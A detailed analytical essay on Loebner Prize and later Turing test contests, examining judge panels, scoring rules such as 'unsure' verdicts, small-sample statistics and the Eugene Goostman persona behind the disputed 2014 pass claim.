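The 2011 contest, at the University of Exeter, came closest to a controlled comparison of judges. In the morning, two academics and two technology journalists judged four programs, each paired with a person. In the afternoon, four pupils aged 12 to 14 judged the same programs in shorter, ten-minute rounds. Every judge on both panels identified the machine each time. The judges also ranked the programs, and the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) page lists their average ranks, where a lower number is better.

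| Program | Adult panel | Junior panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 |
| ChipVivant | 3 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 |

Rosette went from first place to last, and Tutor from last to joint first. Each panel had only four judges, so some of this may be luck. If all eight judges had ranked at random, a program's average rank would typically have differed by about 0.8 places between the panels, but Rosette's differed by 1.75. An earlier vote also suggests that the adults' order was not an accident. In June, 12 staff and students had voted on the programs' written answers to 20 set questions, and their votes put the four finalists in the same order as the adult judges did in October.

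The winner depended on which panel the organisers asked, perhaps because the pupils wanted different things from a conversation or because ten minutes suited different programs.

### The person beside the program

When a judge has to choose the human from a pair, the program only has to seem more human than the person beside it. At Surrey, Jabberwock's average score of 1.928 was far below either person's, but Judge 4 gave Jabberwock a 4 and the man a 1. If the two had been a pair and the judge had formed the same impressions, the judge would have picked Jabberwock as the human. A program's chance of fooling a judge in a paired test therefore depends on how often its good conversations coincide with a person's bad ones.

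By chance, the judges and hidden humans at the 2010 contest in Los Angeles all came from the same departments, engineering and computer science. Bruce Wilcox, whose program Suzette won, described the contest on the website Slashdot in *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge*. The organisers had planned to use professors from several departments as judges, but these dropped out. The hidden humans were students, and some had chatted with the judges beforehand, so they had to use false names.

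In the first round, Suzette got stuck and repeated everything the judge typed. In the third, a judge kept asking who it would vote for in an election, and its replies became irritated, then angry, then bored in tone. Suzette tied for second place on points. But the student paired with it in the third round had been vague and confusing, and the judge chose Suzette as the human. No judge mistook any other program for a human, so that one verdict decided the prize. Wilcox was not a neutral observer, but he had little reason to invent a story that gave a confused student much of the credit for his win.

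A hidden human can also make the programs' task harder. The contest gave an award to the person judges found most human, and the journalist and science-fiction writer Charles Platt won it in 1994. *Mind vs. Machine* (Christian, 2011) quotes him as saying he did it by "being moody, irritable, and obnoxious". Platt's method may have worked because a bad mood normally has a cause that a person can explain. Whalen's bad-tempered cleaner could produce the insult but couldn't explain the mood behind it.

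Brian Christian, an American writer, prepared for months to be a hidden human at the 2009 contest in Brighton. An organiser told him that he was human and should just be himself. Christian thought this advice was naive, or at worst a way of "fixing the fight", because programmers had studied huge numbers of test conversations while their human rivals turned up unprepared. He had read the 2008 transcripts and found the hidden humans so dull that judges apologised for boring them.

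Christian later described his tactics to The Paris Review. He tried to get past small talk quickly, since programs can do it by rote. He sometimes finished a judge's sentence or answered the next question before it came. If a judge asked about the weather, he would say it was grey and rainy, but that he lived in Seattle and was used to it, which gave the judge something to follow up. He won the award for the most human human, and wrote in Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* that none of the judges took him for a computer.

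His success can't show that the preparation worked, because he didn't also compete unprepared. He admitted that trying too hard can seem false, and that nobody can know in advance whether a judge will be their kind of person. Stuart Shieber, the referee who had criticised the Boston contest, accused him in American Scientist (2011) of reading too much into his experience. Shieber's objection applies to the lessons about humanity that Christian drew from the day. The narrower point about scoring doesn't depend on those lessons, because a program paired with Christian faced a harder test than one paired with the vague student in Los Angeles.

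### The contest without hidden humans

Even in the years with hidden humans, programs often won the annual prize without deceiving the judges. When judges had identified every program, as in 2011, they still had to rank them, and could only do so by deciding which they found more human or simply liked better. The website Chip Vivant (2012) thanks the judges of the 2012 contest, who knew that the winning program was a chatbot "but were understanding, indulgent". One judge told its programmer that it was the only chatbot that had really seemed to engage with her.

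In 2019, its last year, the contest dropped the Turing test. Over four days at Swansea University, members of the public, including schoolchildren, talked to 17 programs, knowing that all of them were machines. The public's votes replaced the usual judges' verdicts, although a selected jury also voted for the programs it liked best. The winner was Mitsuku, by Steve Worswick, which had also won the previous three contests. Because there were no hidden humans, nobody could make an identification error, and the result measured only which programs people preferred.

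The table below gives the conditions and results for the years with the clearest records. The scores from 2001, 2003 and 2004 to 2006 are on different scales.

| Year | Judges | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Eight from the media | Set topics; two conversations per terminal | Five judges took the same person for a program |
| 1995 | All from the computer industry | Any topic | Programs did worse than in earlier years |
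| 2000 | Panel details not confirmed | Any topic; verdicts after 5 and 15 minutes | 91%, then 93% correct |
| 2001 | Mixed panel, including Loebner | One-to-one | People 24 and 19; best program 14 |
| 2003 | Nine, mostly European | One-to-one, five minutes | People 3.867 and 3.667; best program 1.928 |
| 2004 and 2006 | Four tests per program | Side by side, over 20 minutes | Top program score 48, then 28 |
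| 2009 | Psychologist, linguist, computer scientist, technology presenter | Five minutes with each of a pair | No program passed |
| 2010 | Engineering and computer science staff | Pairs, 25 minutes | One judge chose a program over a person |
| 2011, adults | Two academics, two journalists | Pairs | No judge fooled; Rosette first |
| 2011, juniors | Four pupils | Pairs, ten minutes | No judge fooled; Tutor and Zoe tied for first |
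| 2019 | Public, plus a jury | Known programs, no hidden humans | Mitsuku won |

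## Reading 2008: the dispute over expert judges

The University of Reading hosted the 2008 Loebner Prize, and Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah designed the final as both a competition between programs and an experiment on judges. They recruited 24 judges and hid pairs of two people or two programs among the usual pairs of one person and one program. Three of the judges, all philosophers, then published an article saying they had easily identified the programs. Shah and Warwick checked the philosophers' verdicts against the records and replied that more than two in five of those verdicts were wrong.

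### Ninety-six tests

According to Shah, over a hundred people aged 8 to 64 judged the preliminary round in June and July, talking to 13 programs one at a time. The organisers invited the six programs that had most often scored 50 or more for conversational ability. The Independent reported that one of them, Alice, dropped out because its team could not set it up in time. That left Elbot, Eugene Goostman, Brother Jerome, Jabberwacky and Ultra Hal.

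At the final on 12 October, each judge had five minutes to question two hidden parties at once on a split screen. The judge then decided whether one, both or neither was a machine, gave any machine a score out of 100, and guessed the sex, age and first language of any human. Each judge did this with four pairs, making 96 tests in total. The panel included computer scientists, philosophers, journalists and local people who had answered the university's press releases. According to Shah and Warwick, this was the first Loebner contest to use children and teenagers as judges and hidden humans.

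Sixty of the tests paired a program with a person, 24 paired two people, and the remaining 12 paired two programs. Warwick and Shah (2016) explain in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests* that Alice's withdrawal left gaps in the schedule, which they filled with pairs of programs using Elbot and Eugene Goostman. These control pairs were meant to catch judges who reported one human and one machine every time without thinking.

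The organisers did not announce these pairs, and Lafsky reports in *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?* that the judges were told to expect one program and one person. A judge who believed this would have made at least one mistake in every control pair. Even with no other mistakes, such a judge would have got only 60 of the 96 tests (62.5 per cent) completely right.

### How many judges did each program deceive?

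Elbot won the bronze medal by deceiving three of the 12 judges who talked with it and a person side by side. Deceiving one more would have taken it past the 30 per cent that Warwick and Shah treat as Turing's pass mark. But with only 12 tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Elbot's success rate runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. Shah conceded that 12 tests per program was a small sample, but pointed out that programs had faced even fewer in the five previous contests.

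Sources disagree about how many judges the other programs deceived. Shah (2008), in *Winner of 2008 Loebner Prize for Artificial Intelligence*, says Eugene Goostman, later famous for its results at Bletchley Park and the Royal Society, deceived one judge. Lafsky says it deceived about 10 per cent of the judges. Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, reported the day after the final that each of the five programs had fooled at least one judge.

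The total number of deceptions shows that not every program fooled a judge. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Deception-detection and machine intelligence in practical Turing tests* (2010), gives a deception rate of 8.33 per cent in the 60 human-machine tests, which is five deceptions. Elbot accounts for three. Lafsky describes another by Ultra Hal, which won over a judge with a pun about eating something at "8-something" in the morning. That leaves one for Eugene Goostman, or 8 per cent of its 12 tests, which Lafsky presumably rounded up, and none for Brother Jerome or Jabberwacky. If every program had fooled a judge, there would have been at least seven deceptions.

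Eugene Goostman deceived one judge, Will Pavia, a journalist at The Times. Pavia began by asking both parties whether they were the human or the computer. The program replied with a story about programmer friends and an engine that shouted "Aye-aye, Master!" at any input. Pavia complained that it kept changing the subject and ought to be a politician, but he still marked it as human. The human answered "What do you think?", and he told her that this was just what he would expect from a computer. He marked her as a machine after she also said she didn't know Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president.

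Pavia, a judge at Reading, asked a French librarian about Sarah Palin and thought she knew too little about American politics to be human. He never asked the program about Palin, so he had no second answer to compare with hers. In Boston, some judges had likewise mistaken Cynthia Clay for a program because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

In a comment on her blog, Shah wrote that Pavia, the Times journalist, had also taken Elbot for a human when it was paired with the same woman. If so, two of the day's five deceptions involved the same judge and the same hidden human. The woman was recognised as human when she was paired with Ultra Hal.

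### The philosophers' account

Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009) wrote in *Turing's Imitation Game* that a couple of questions were usually enough to show that even the best programs were nowhere near intelligent. Luciano Floridi opened one conversation by asking, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human pointed out that the test did not allow hand-holding, while the chatbot Jabberwacky answered, "We live in eternity. So, yeah, no. We don't believe." The human turned out to be Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, whom the organisers had recruited on the spot. Mariarosaria Taddeo asked whether Oxford was north of London if London was south of Oxford, and how the colour red smelled.

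The three philosophers thought that some programs had fooled judges because those judges asked useless questions. They proposed two rules. A question should be as informative as possible, as in Twenty Questions, and it should be hard to answer without understanding it. "Are you a computer?" breaks the first rule because a person and a program can both say no. "What do you do for a living?" breaks the second because a programmer can easily prepare a reply. The philosophers wrote that if all the judges had followed these rules, their first question would almost always have been enough, as it "certainly was" for the three of them.

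Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what is right about this advice and what it leaves out:

odds of human after the answer = odds of human before × P(answer | human) ÷ P(answer | machine)

Here P(answer | human) is the probability that a person would give that answer. A good question makes the two probabilities very different. But the judge has to estimate both, so knowing how programs fail is not enough. Pavia's question about Palin followed the philosophers' first rule quite well, but it misled him because he badly underestimated how likely a person was to say "Sorry don't know her". The odds before the answer also matter, and the control pairs made those hard to guess.

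The philosophers also objected to the choice of judges. They argued that people test a nuclear power station more strictly than a house's central heating, and saw no reason to leave the testing of artificial intelligence to the "untrained, naïve and often uninformed" man in the street. Shah had already rejected such an argument on her blog, arguing that everybody will have to live with these machines. The organisers added in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) that a large cross-section of society could serve as Turing's "average interrogator".

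The right choice of judges depends on what the test is for. Turing predicted how often an average interrogator would be right, and only fairly ordinary judges can test that prediction. Trained judges would be better for finding out whether a program has any weaknesses. However, the philosophers who argued for expert judges also relied on the claim that they had judged well themselves.

### The organisers check the verdicts

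The philosophers took part in nine of the 96 tests. The organisers, Shah and Warwick, reported in *Hidden Interlocutor Misidentification in Practical Turing Tests* that the philosophers' combined rate of correct identification was under 56 per cent. The philosophers had mistaken machines for humans and humans for machines, then wrote their article, subtitled "Still an Impossible Challenge for All Machines and Some Judges", believing these verdicts were right.

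A rate just under 56 per cent could mean five correct tests out of nine, or ten correct verdicts on 18 hidden parties. Five out of nine has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 86 per cent, so the philosophers might have been excellent judges who were unlucky, or quite poor ones. If the rate is the share of hidden parties judged correctly, a judge who called every party human would have done at least as well across the whole final, since 108 of the 192 hidden parties (56 per cent) were people.

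The control pairs may explain some of the mistakes. The philosophers learned of these pairs only because Matteo Turilli became convinced, correctly, that both his partners were programs. Before that, they presumably assumed that each pair contained one human. A judge who assumed this and met two people had to call one of them a machine, however human both seemed. The abstract of the reply does not give the number of controls among the nine tests.

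The organisers also had a stake in the argument. Before the contest, Warwick had said that machines were "getting extremely close" to passing and that it would be tremendously exciting if this happened at Reading. The philosophers' article described half a century of "more or less zero progress" and attributed the programs' few successes to bad questioning. If that was true, Elbot's three deceptions revealed little about Elbot. Shah and Warwick therefore had good reason to want to show that sceptical academics were fooled too. They replied in an angry tone, accusing "Floridi and his students" of inadequate research.

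This is a reason to be careful with their explanation of the errors, but a weaker reason to doubt the count. The organisers knew who had been typing and had each judge's verdict. The philosophers had only part of this information, and they were reporting on their own performance, with reputations to protect.

They also misremembered part of the conversations. They wrote that Floridi asked how many CDs would fit in a jewellery box, and that the human gave an explanation but the computer "blew it badly". In the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts* (2008), only Hodges is asked that question, and he replies that with "loads of bling" the box might hold a dozen. Jabberwacky is asked instead how to put a painting on a wall with a pair of shoes and a toothbrush, and answers, "If I could, I wouldn't." The error hardly matters to the verdict, since Jabberwacky's other answers were hopeless,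 but it suggests that the article was a less reliable record of the day than its tone implied.

The philosophers claimed to have recognised every party immediately in their nine tests. Even one wrong verdict would refute that claim, and by the organisers' count there were at least four. Nine tests are far too few, however, to measure how good the philosophers were as judges, or to show that experts judge worse than lay people.

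The philosophers' confidence was understandable, because a conversation in a Turing test seems to fit the judge's verdict whether the verdict is right or wrong. They later learned some of the answers, including Hodges's identity and the truth about Turilli's pair, and both supported their view of themselves. Shah and Warwick remarked in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head* that some judges had dismissed certain programs as little more than copies of ELIZA while wrongly ranking others as human. Recognising Jabberwacky easily probably made these judges more confident about the harder cases, where they had less reason for confidence.

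Scott Jensen, a judge in the preliminary round, was even surer. He wrote in the comments on Shah's announcement of the winner that "none of the computer programs could have fooled me". He had tested them with questions such as "My car is red. What color is my car?", which only Eugene Goostman could answer and still remember later. But all 13 parties in the preliminary round were programs, so he had never tried his method on a confusing human. Another judge, whom Shah quotes in the same post, found the first two pairs quite easy to tell apart and the third impossible, and so knew which verdict was unreliable.

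### Power over solidarity

Shah and Warwick blamed the philosophers' errors on a style of questioning they called "power over solidarity". In the study of conversation, power means that one speaker controls the exchange, and solidarity means that the speakers treat each other as equals and look for common ground. A judge who relies on power asks test questions and marks the answers, while one who relies on solidarity chats, offers a few personal details and notices whether the other party responds to them. In a *Practical Turing Tests* blog post, Shah (2009) quotes the reply's suggestion that the strategy of power "resulted in a low correct identification rate".

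Trick questions may make people and programs harder to tell apart, because they invite witty evasions from both. People sometimes tease, object to the question or refuse to answer, and programs of the period did the same to hide their lack of understanding. Elbot was especially good at this. When a judge asked whether it understood the point of a Turing test, it replied that some people would not pass one themselves, and asked why anyone would inflict it on computers.

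Friendly conversation could also expose a program, even with questions the philosophers considered useless. One judge asked Jabberwacky whether it was a robot, where it was from and what it did for a living. It said it was a human from California and made "sortware". When the judge asked what sort of software, it answered, "Soup? Taco ain't a soup." A programmer could easily prepare for the opening questions, but not for the follow-up.

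Still, nobody compared the two styles properly. The philosophers differed from the other judges in more than their questions, and they may have met harder pairs. To test the explanation, an organiser would have to assign judges to a style at random and give both groups the same mix of hidden parties. In the published conversations, judges using each style made mistakes. Pavia began with a blunt challenge and misidentified both parties. Another judge, known as J1, made small talk about films and the weather and mistook a person for a machine.

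### Two humans on the screen

J1 was a native English speaker aged 35 to 44. His hidden parties were a woman and a younger man, neither of them native English speakers. When he asked the woman whether she was a fan of science fiction, she said it depended. She hadn't noticed that morning's rain. When he asked whether she was there "In a human or non human capacity", she again said it depended and asked what he thought.

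The man was an international student who kept asking J1's questions back to him and misread one about the town of Reading. But he recovered, said it had been fun getting wet in the rain, and asked whether J1 had enjoyed it. When J1 said he had preferred the snow, the student asked, "did it snow as well ?" He had picked up the new word and connected it to the rain they had just discussed, which Jabberwacky rarely did.

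J1 decided that the woman was a man and the student was a machine. He gave the student 60 out of 100 for conversation, above the 50 that had counted in a program's favour in the preliminary round. The woman had arguably been more evasive than the student. If J1 assumed that one of the two had to be a program, he may have picked the student because of the misunderstanding about Reading, but we can't tell from his verdict alone whether he reasoned this way.

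Among the other human-human pairs, the judge in 12 of the 24 tests correctly recognised at least one party as human but got that person's sex wrong. The judges probably had some skill at telling the sexes apart, although Shah and Warwick's description of this result as 50 per cent correct classification makes it sound like guessing. A judge who tossed a coin for each person's sex would get at least one wrong in three-quarters of the pairs, not half. The comparison is inexact because the judges could also leave the question unanswered.

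The judges' mistakes often followed stereotypes. A local newspaper reporter classified a woman who said she was studying for a master's degree in cybernetics as a male teenager. In the same test, the reporter classified a talkative man who was annoyed about the lack of free coffee as a woman. Just after one in the afternoon, another judge greeted both parties with "Good evening, lady". One of them, a man, replied, "Wrong guess, I'm afraid", but the judge still recorded him as female.

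Perhaps that judge thought the man was lying, as the man in Turing's parlour game is supposed to. But the organisers had told the hidden humans at Reading to be themselves, and nobody had asked them to imitate the opposite sex. So the judges made these mistakes about people who were not trying to deceive them.

In her thesis, Shah also tested people who had not taken part in the conversations. Following Kenneth Colby's method from 1972, she gave readers transcripts from one of her three experiments, and more than one in three misidentified a hidden party. These readers did not have to type in two conversations at once, so the rush of the five-minute format can't explain their errors. But they depended on the original judge's questions, and a poor question left them with as little evidence as the judge had. Researchers have since repeated this kind of test with language models.

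## Bletchley Park 2012 and the Royal Society 2014: format, scoring and a persona

After the 2008 contest, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised two more series of Turing tests, without the Loebner Prize. The first took place on 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, at Bletchley Park, where he had worked as a wartime codebreaker. The second took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, sixty years after his death. At the end of the second series, Warwick announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The organisers later published the conversations behind this claim, which show that the result depended heavily on how one counts the judges who said they were unsure.

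### Two formats on one day

The 2012 experiment was meant to find out which of the two formats is harder for a machine. Thirty judges each completed six five-minute rounds, for a total of 180 tests. Half were controls, in which the judge met one person, two people or two programs. In the other 90, the judge questioned either a single program (the one-to-one format, 30 tests) or a program and a person side by side (simultaneous comparison, 60 tests).

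Judges failed to identify the programs correctly in 7 of the 30 one-to-one tests (23 per cent) and 8 of the 60 simultaneous tests (13 per cent), according to Shah and colleagues, who concluded that simultaneous comparison was almost twice as difficult for the machine.

The samples are too small to support this. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about 7 points against the prediction to 27 points in its favour. If the two formats were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 18 per cent of the time. An experiment would need roughly 230 tests in each format to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

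The gap also depends on two one-to-one tests in which the judge was unsure about the program. Without them, the programs deceived judges in 5 of 30 one-to-one tests (17 per cent) and 8 of 60 simultaneous tests (13 per cent), which is hardly a difference. Some of the errors were also not independent. A judge who gave her name as Cathy mistook a joke-telling program for a person, and about twenty minutes later a judge called Cathy, presumably the same one, made the same mistake about Eugene Goostman.

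The paper's claim about the formats could still be right. In one one-to-one test, a judge spent five minutes with a program that answered almost everything with "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". It even answered "No" when asked whether it would rather spend its days on a beach or visit historic places, yet the judge decided it was human. A person answering in a second window would probably have chosen one, and the judge might then have noticed that the program's answer was odd. Programs also did slightly better in one-to-one tests, even though judges had about twice as long to expose them.

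To choose between the formats, one would also need to know how often the one-to-one judges correctly identified people as human, because they may just have been more inclined to answer "human". Shah and colleagues treat the 30 one-to-one tests with a person as controls and don't report the results of those tests alongside the others.

### People who sounded like machines

One of the hidden humans at Bletchley Park was Warwick himself, and none of his six judges classified him as human. In one of these conversations, printed in Warwick and Shah's *Intelligent Agents*, the judge says "I'm good" and Warwick asks whether that is a name, as in *The Good Life*, a British television comedy about a couple called Tom and Barbara Good. *Intelligent Agents* suggests that the judge decided Warwick was definitely a machine because the judge had never heard of the programme. The mistake was reasonable,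 because programs of the time also responded to a single word with something that seemed irrelevant. But Warwick had spent years studying judges' mistakes, so his results are a poor guide to how an ordinary person would have done.

Another hidden human told a judge "I do not have a name", could not recall going to school or working, and claimed never to have been to Bletchley Park, where the test was taking place. The judge took this person for a machine. Warwick and Shah think the person may have understood the question about Bletchley Park to mean earlier visits. They also think the person went too far in following the instruction to protect their identity.

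The instruction probably did cause some of these errors, because something similar happened in 2014. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) prints a conversation in which a hidden human twice says they don't know their own name, and the judge marked them as a machine. Warwick and Shah attribute the mistake to poor conversation, but the organisers had asked hidden humans not to reveal who they were. Another hidden human that year said her name was Patricia, and her judge recognised her as human.

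Joking could make a hidden human seem more or less human to a judge. In 2012, a judge asked one about the European football championship, and the person claimed to be the Portuguese footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. The judge correctly marked this person as human. In 2014, a judge asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied, "The same as right hands, and how about you?" The judge decided she was a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah suggest that judges tend to associate humour with machines. The Ronaldo joke is a counterexample, and a judge who asks about left hands may well expect a program to answer with a joke.

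### Five programs at the Royal Society

The 2014 tests all used simultaneous comparison, with 30 judges, 30 hidden humans and five programs. Each judge completed five tests, one with each program, and with a different person each time. Each of the 150 tests lasted five minutes in total for both conversations.

The organisers told the judges that each pair would contain one person and one program, and asked them to confirm by email that they had understood. But the judges marked each party separately on the score sheet as human, machine or unsure, so they could call both parties human even though they knew one was a program.

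The published accounts differ on what the judges could see when they filled in the sheet. Warwick and Shah's main report on the event says that both conversations remained visible, but their 2016 paper, *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, says that the screen cut off and judges had to rely on their first impressions. This matters because judges can more easily notice that a reply ignored the question on a second reading.

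The judges included a Fellow of the Royal Society, three university professors, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. Warwick and Shah admit that the panel was better educated than the "average interrogators" Turing had imagined.

Judges failed to identify Eugene Goostman correctly in 10 of its 30 tests, Elbot in 8, JFred in 6, Ultra Hal in 4 and Cleverbot in 2. In total, they failed in 30 of the 150 tests, or 20 per cent.

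### Recounting Eugene Goostman's result

The announced figure for Eugene Goostman was 33 per cent. Warwick and Shah print the ten conversations behind it, along with the judges' verdicts. Six judges called the program human, and four were unsure. Counting only the six as deceived gives 20 per cent, so the announced figure also includes the four who were unsure.

Three more judges correctly identified Eugene as a machine but failed to identify the person beside it as human. Two called both parties machines, and the third was unsure about the person. If a "right identification" requires getting both parties right, 13 of the 30 judges (43 per cent) failed to make one. Warwick and Shah preferred 33 per cent and described their approach as relatively strict. It is stricter than the rule that gives 43 per cent but more lenient than the one that gives 20 per cent.

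All three percentages omit most of the judges' verdicts on the hidden humans. The table shows the verdicts on both parties in Eugene's 30 tests, reconstructed from the published results.

| Verdict | Eugene Goostman | The person beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 23 |
| Unsure | 4 | 2 |
| Machine | 20 | 5 |

The judges recognised the person as human in 77 per cent of the tests and called Eugene human in 20 per cent. If they had been unable to tell Eugene from a person, the two figures would have been about the same.

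In Turing's 1950 game, the interrogator has to say which party is which and cannot answer "unsure". The 2014 verdicts allow a rough estimate of the results under that rule. In three of the 30 tests, the judge called the person a machine and was either unsure about Eugene or thought it was human, so would presumably have chosen Eugene as the human. In seven tests, the judge gave both parties the same verdict and could have chosen either. In the other 20, the judge rated the person as more likely to be human. A forced choice would therefore have produced between 3 and 10 errors. If the seven undecided cases had split evenly, the error rate would have been about 22 per cent.

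Thirty judges is also a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for ten out of 30 runs from about 19 to 51 per cent, so Eugene's long-run rate could have been well below the 30 per cent threshold or well above it. Counting only the six judges who called it human, the interval runs from about 10 to 37 per cent. A program with a long-run rate of 25 per cent would still escape identification at least ten times out of 30 in about one series in five.

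Eugene was also the best of five programs, and the top score in a group tends to be higher than that program's long-run rate. If all five had the same long-run rate of 20 per cent, their average on the day, there would still be about a 27 per cent chance that at least one would escape identification ten times or more. The programs probably weren't all equally good, but the result is only weak evidence that Eugene's long-run rate was above 30 per cent.

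A single verdict could also have changed the announcement. With nine escapes, Eugene would have scored exactly 30 per cent. It would have failed under the rule in Warwick and Shah's main report, which requires a score above 30 per cent, but passed under the rule in their later articles, which require 30 per cent or more.

### What an "unsure" verdict is worth

On 7 June 2014, a technical fault left Cleverbot silent for a whole test. The judge tried several openings, remarked that "silence is golden", and finally complimented it on its conversation. Warwick and Shah (2016) report in *Taking the Fifth Amendment in Turing's Imitation Game* that the judge correctly recognised the person in the other window but marked Cleverbot as unsure. The judge knew that each pair contained one program, so could have inferred that Cleverbot was the program. The organisers' rule counted this unsure verdict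 as a point for Cleverbot. No judge at the event called Cleverbot human, so both of its points came from unsure verdicts, and it received at least one of them because it had broken down.

The same rule would have changed the result at Reading in 2008. Technical problems had stopped the program Brother Jerome from answering properly, and the judge was unsure in four of its 12 tests. One of these judges wrote on the score sheet that the test had failed because of technical issues. Those four tests are 33 per cent of the total, the same as Eugene's score in 2014, although Brother Jerome had apparently deceived nobody. Warwick and Shah write that it would be churlish to suggest that Brother Jerome passed the Turing test, but that, if one follows the argument rigorously, "that is exactly what happened."

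Warwick and Shah conclude that a strategy of silence reveals a serious flaw in the Turing test. According to Live Science, Warwick said that even a rock could pass by this measure. But the flaw is in the scoring, because Turing's game required the judge to choose, and the organisers added "unsure" and counted it for the machine. Warwick and Shah considered cancelling tests in which a party stayed silent, but rejected this as unscientific, since researchers should not discard results because they dislike them. They could have kept every test and reported the unsure verdicts separately.

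Eugene's four unsure verdicts came from real conversations, so they are better evidence than Cleverbot's silence, but they did not all mean the same thing. One judge was unsure about both parties. Two others recognised the person as human, which meant that Eugene had to be the program, yet one of them gave Eugene 100 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. The fourth judge, who had asked about left hands, was sure that the woman was a machine, so she came close to mistaking Eugene for the human. Counting all four verdicts as successes for Eugene, or all four as failures, hides these differences.

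### How the program kept its judges busy

A team led by the software engineer Vladimir Veselov built Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, who had a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. It had also won first prize at Bletchley Park. *Chatbot Eugene put to Turing test wins first prize* (2012) attributes the win partly to a realistic personality that stayed consistent from reply to reply.

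In the ten published conversations, the program relied more on asking questions than on its life story. It asked all ten judges where they lived or came from, and seven of them what they did for a living. It often asked these questions after avoiding the judge's own. "And I forgot to ask you where you are from" could follow almost any reply, and a polite judge would then answer it instead of repeating the original question.

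The first of the ten judges, an actress and writer, began by asking Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. It replied that she was giving it "the third degree" and asked about her job. When she told it, it said it would read her books if they weren't too tedious. She criticised its grammar and called it a bit rude, and it told her to calm down. It had still not answered the question about breakfast. Meanwhile, the woman in the other window told the judge that her most painful memory was of doing badly in her school exams. The judge decided that this woman was definitely a machine and that Eugene was a person who spoke English as a second language.

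Warwick and Shah's only criticism of the woman's answers is that they were perhaps "a bit dull", and they make similar remarks about many of the other hidden humans. Some of this dullness came from slow typing. In the test with the question about left hands, the woman took 79 seconds to answer a question about the scent of new-mown hay. She gave three replies in all, while Eugene, which usually answered within a few seconds, gave nine. Judges spent more time on the faster conversation, which left even less time for the person.

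The format largely explains the program's advantage here. The hidden humans had no particular reason to work hard at being recognised, and they had to share five minutes with a program that did not need to type. Judges might have found a person who took a minute to think of a good answer less interesting than a program that gave a bad one immediately.

Warwick and Shah say that Eugene was often less successful when the judge dominated the conversation. Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) credits Eugene's success to idiosyncrasy, inquisitiveness and occasional grammatical errors. These explanations are plausible, but the main report prints only the ten tests in which judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine. Eugene may have asked the other 20 judges where they came from just as often. We would have to compare the two groups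 of conversations to find out whether the questions made a difference.

### The expert and the science writer

One of the six judges who called Eugene human was an expert on machines and robotics. This judge asked both parties their height, weight, gender and age, and what they were aware of at that moment. Eugene gave its height in centimetres and in feet and inches but refused to give its weight, saying its grandfather had taught it not to disclose information about itself. It also said it was "a little boy 13 years old". The judge marked both parties as human.

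Warwick and Shah consider this a notable achievement for Eugene. But most of the expert's questions were easy to prepare for. A programmer can store a height and an age, and any child might refuse to give his weight. The philosophers at Reading in 2008 had warned against such questions. An expert on robots doesn't necessarily know which questions expose a chatbot, and this judge made little use of whatever they knew.

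The organisers' accounts of this verdict also disagree. Two of their articles say that the expert called Eugene human. Warwick and Shah's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* reprints the same conversation but says that the expert was unsure about both parties. If that is correct, only five judges called Eugene human, and the lowest of the three scores falls from 20 to 17 per cent. The same essay gives the highest score as 45 per cent instead of 43, but no whole number of judges out of 30 would produce 45 per cent. The two earlier articles give more detail and agree with each other, so they are probably right.

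Bennie Mols, a Dutch science writer who had written a book about the Turing test, was also a judge. In Communications of the ACM, he describes a conversation with a program that, going by its replies, must have been Elbot. When Mols asked for its opinion of the Turing test, it repeated its 2008 answer about people who wouldn't pass. Chatbots in earlier sessions had given him several variants of this answer. He then asked about the situation in Ukraine, and it promised to get back to him the next day. Finally, it mentioned "my makers" in a long reply that appeared too quickly for anyone to have typed it. Mols was certain, correctly, that it was a program.

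Mols benefited from his familiarity with chatbots, which an expert on robots may not have. He recognised a stock answer, and he chose topics he knew programs handled badly. But these are only two judges, and they talked to different programs. At Bletchley Park, the two most successful judges were non-experts, one of them a young teenager. Even so, Warwick and Shah concede that a machine would have been unlikely to fool 30 per cent of a jury of 12 computer scientists or other experts.

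### Did the persona excuse the program's failures?

The announcement drew immediate criticism, some of it about the threshold. NeuroBanter's *The importance of being Eugene* (2014) treats Turing's figure as only a forecast and prefers the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's standard, which requires a machine to be consistently indistinguishable from people over long periods.

Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, also objected to the persona. In the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he accuses the designers of bending the rules by creating a 13-year-old Ukrainian, because this allowed for a limited ability to communicate. A judge who expects an adult native speaker would count a misunderstood question, a gap in general knowledge or a grammatical mistake against the program, but all three are normal for a child writing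 in a foreign language. Joseph Weintraub's program had used the label "whimsical conversation" in a similar way in Boston.

Warwick and Shah replied, correctly, that Eugene did not reveal the basis of its character in most of these conversations. It mentioned Odessa to two of the ten judges and its age to one. It asked a fourth whether it was a hobby to put tricky questions to "little poor Jewish boys", and introduced a fifth to its guinea pig. No judge learned both its age and where it came from. Warwick and Shah also argue that a program imitating human conversation needs some character, because judges would detect it more easily without one.

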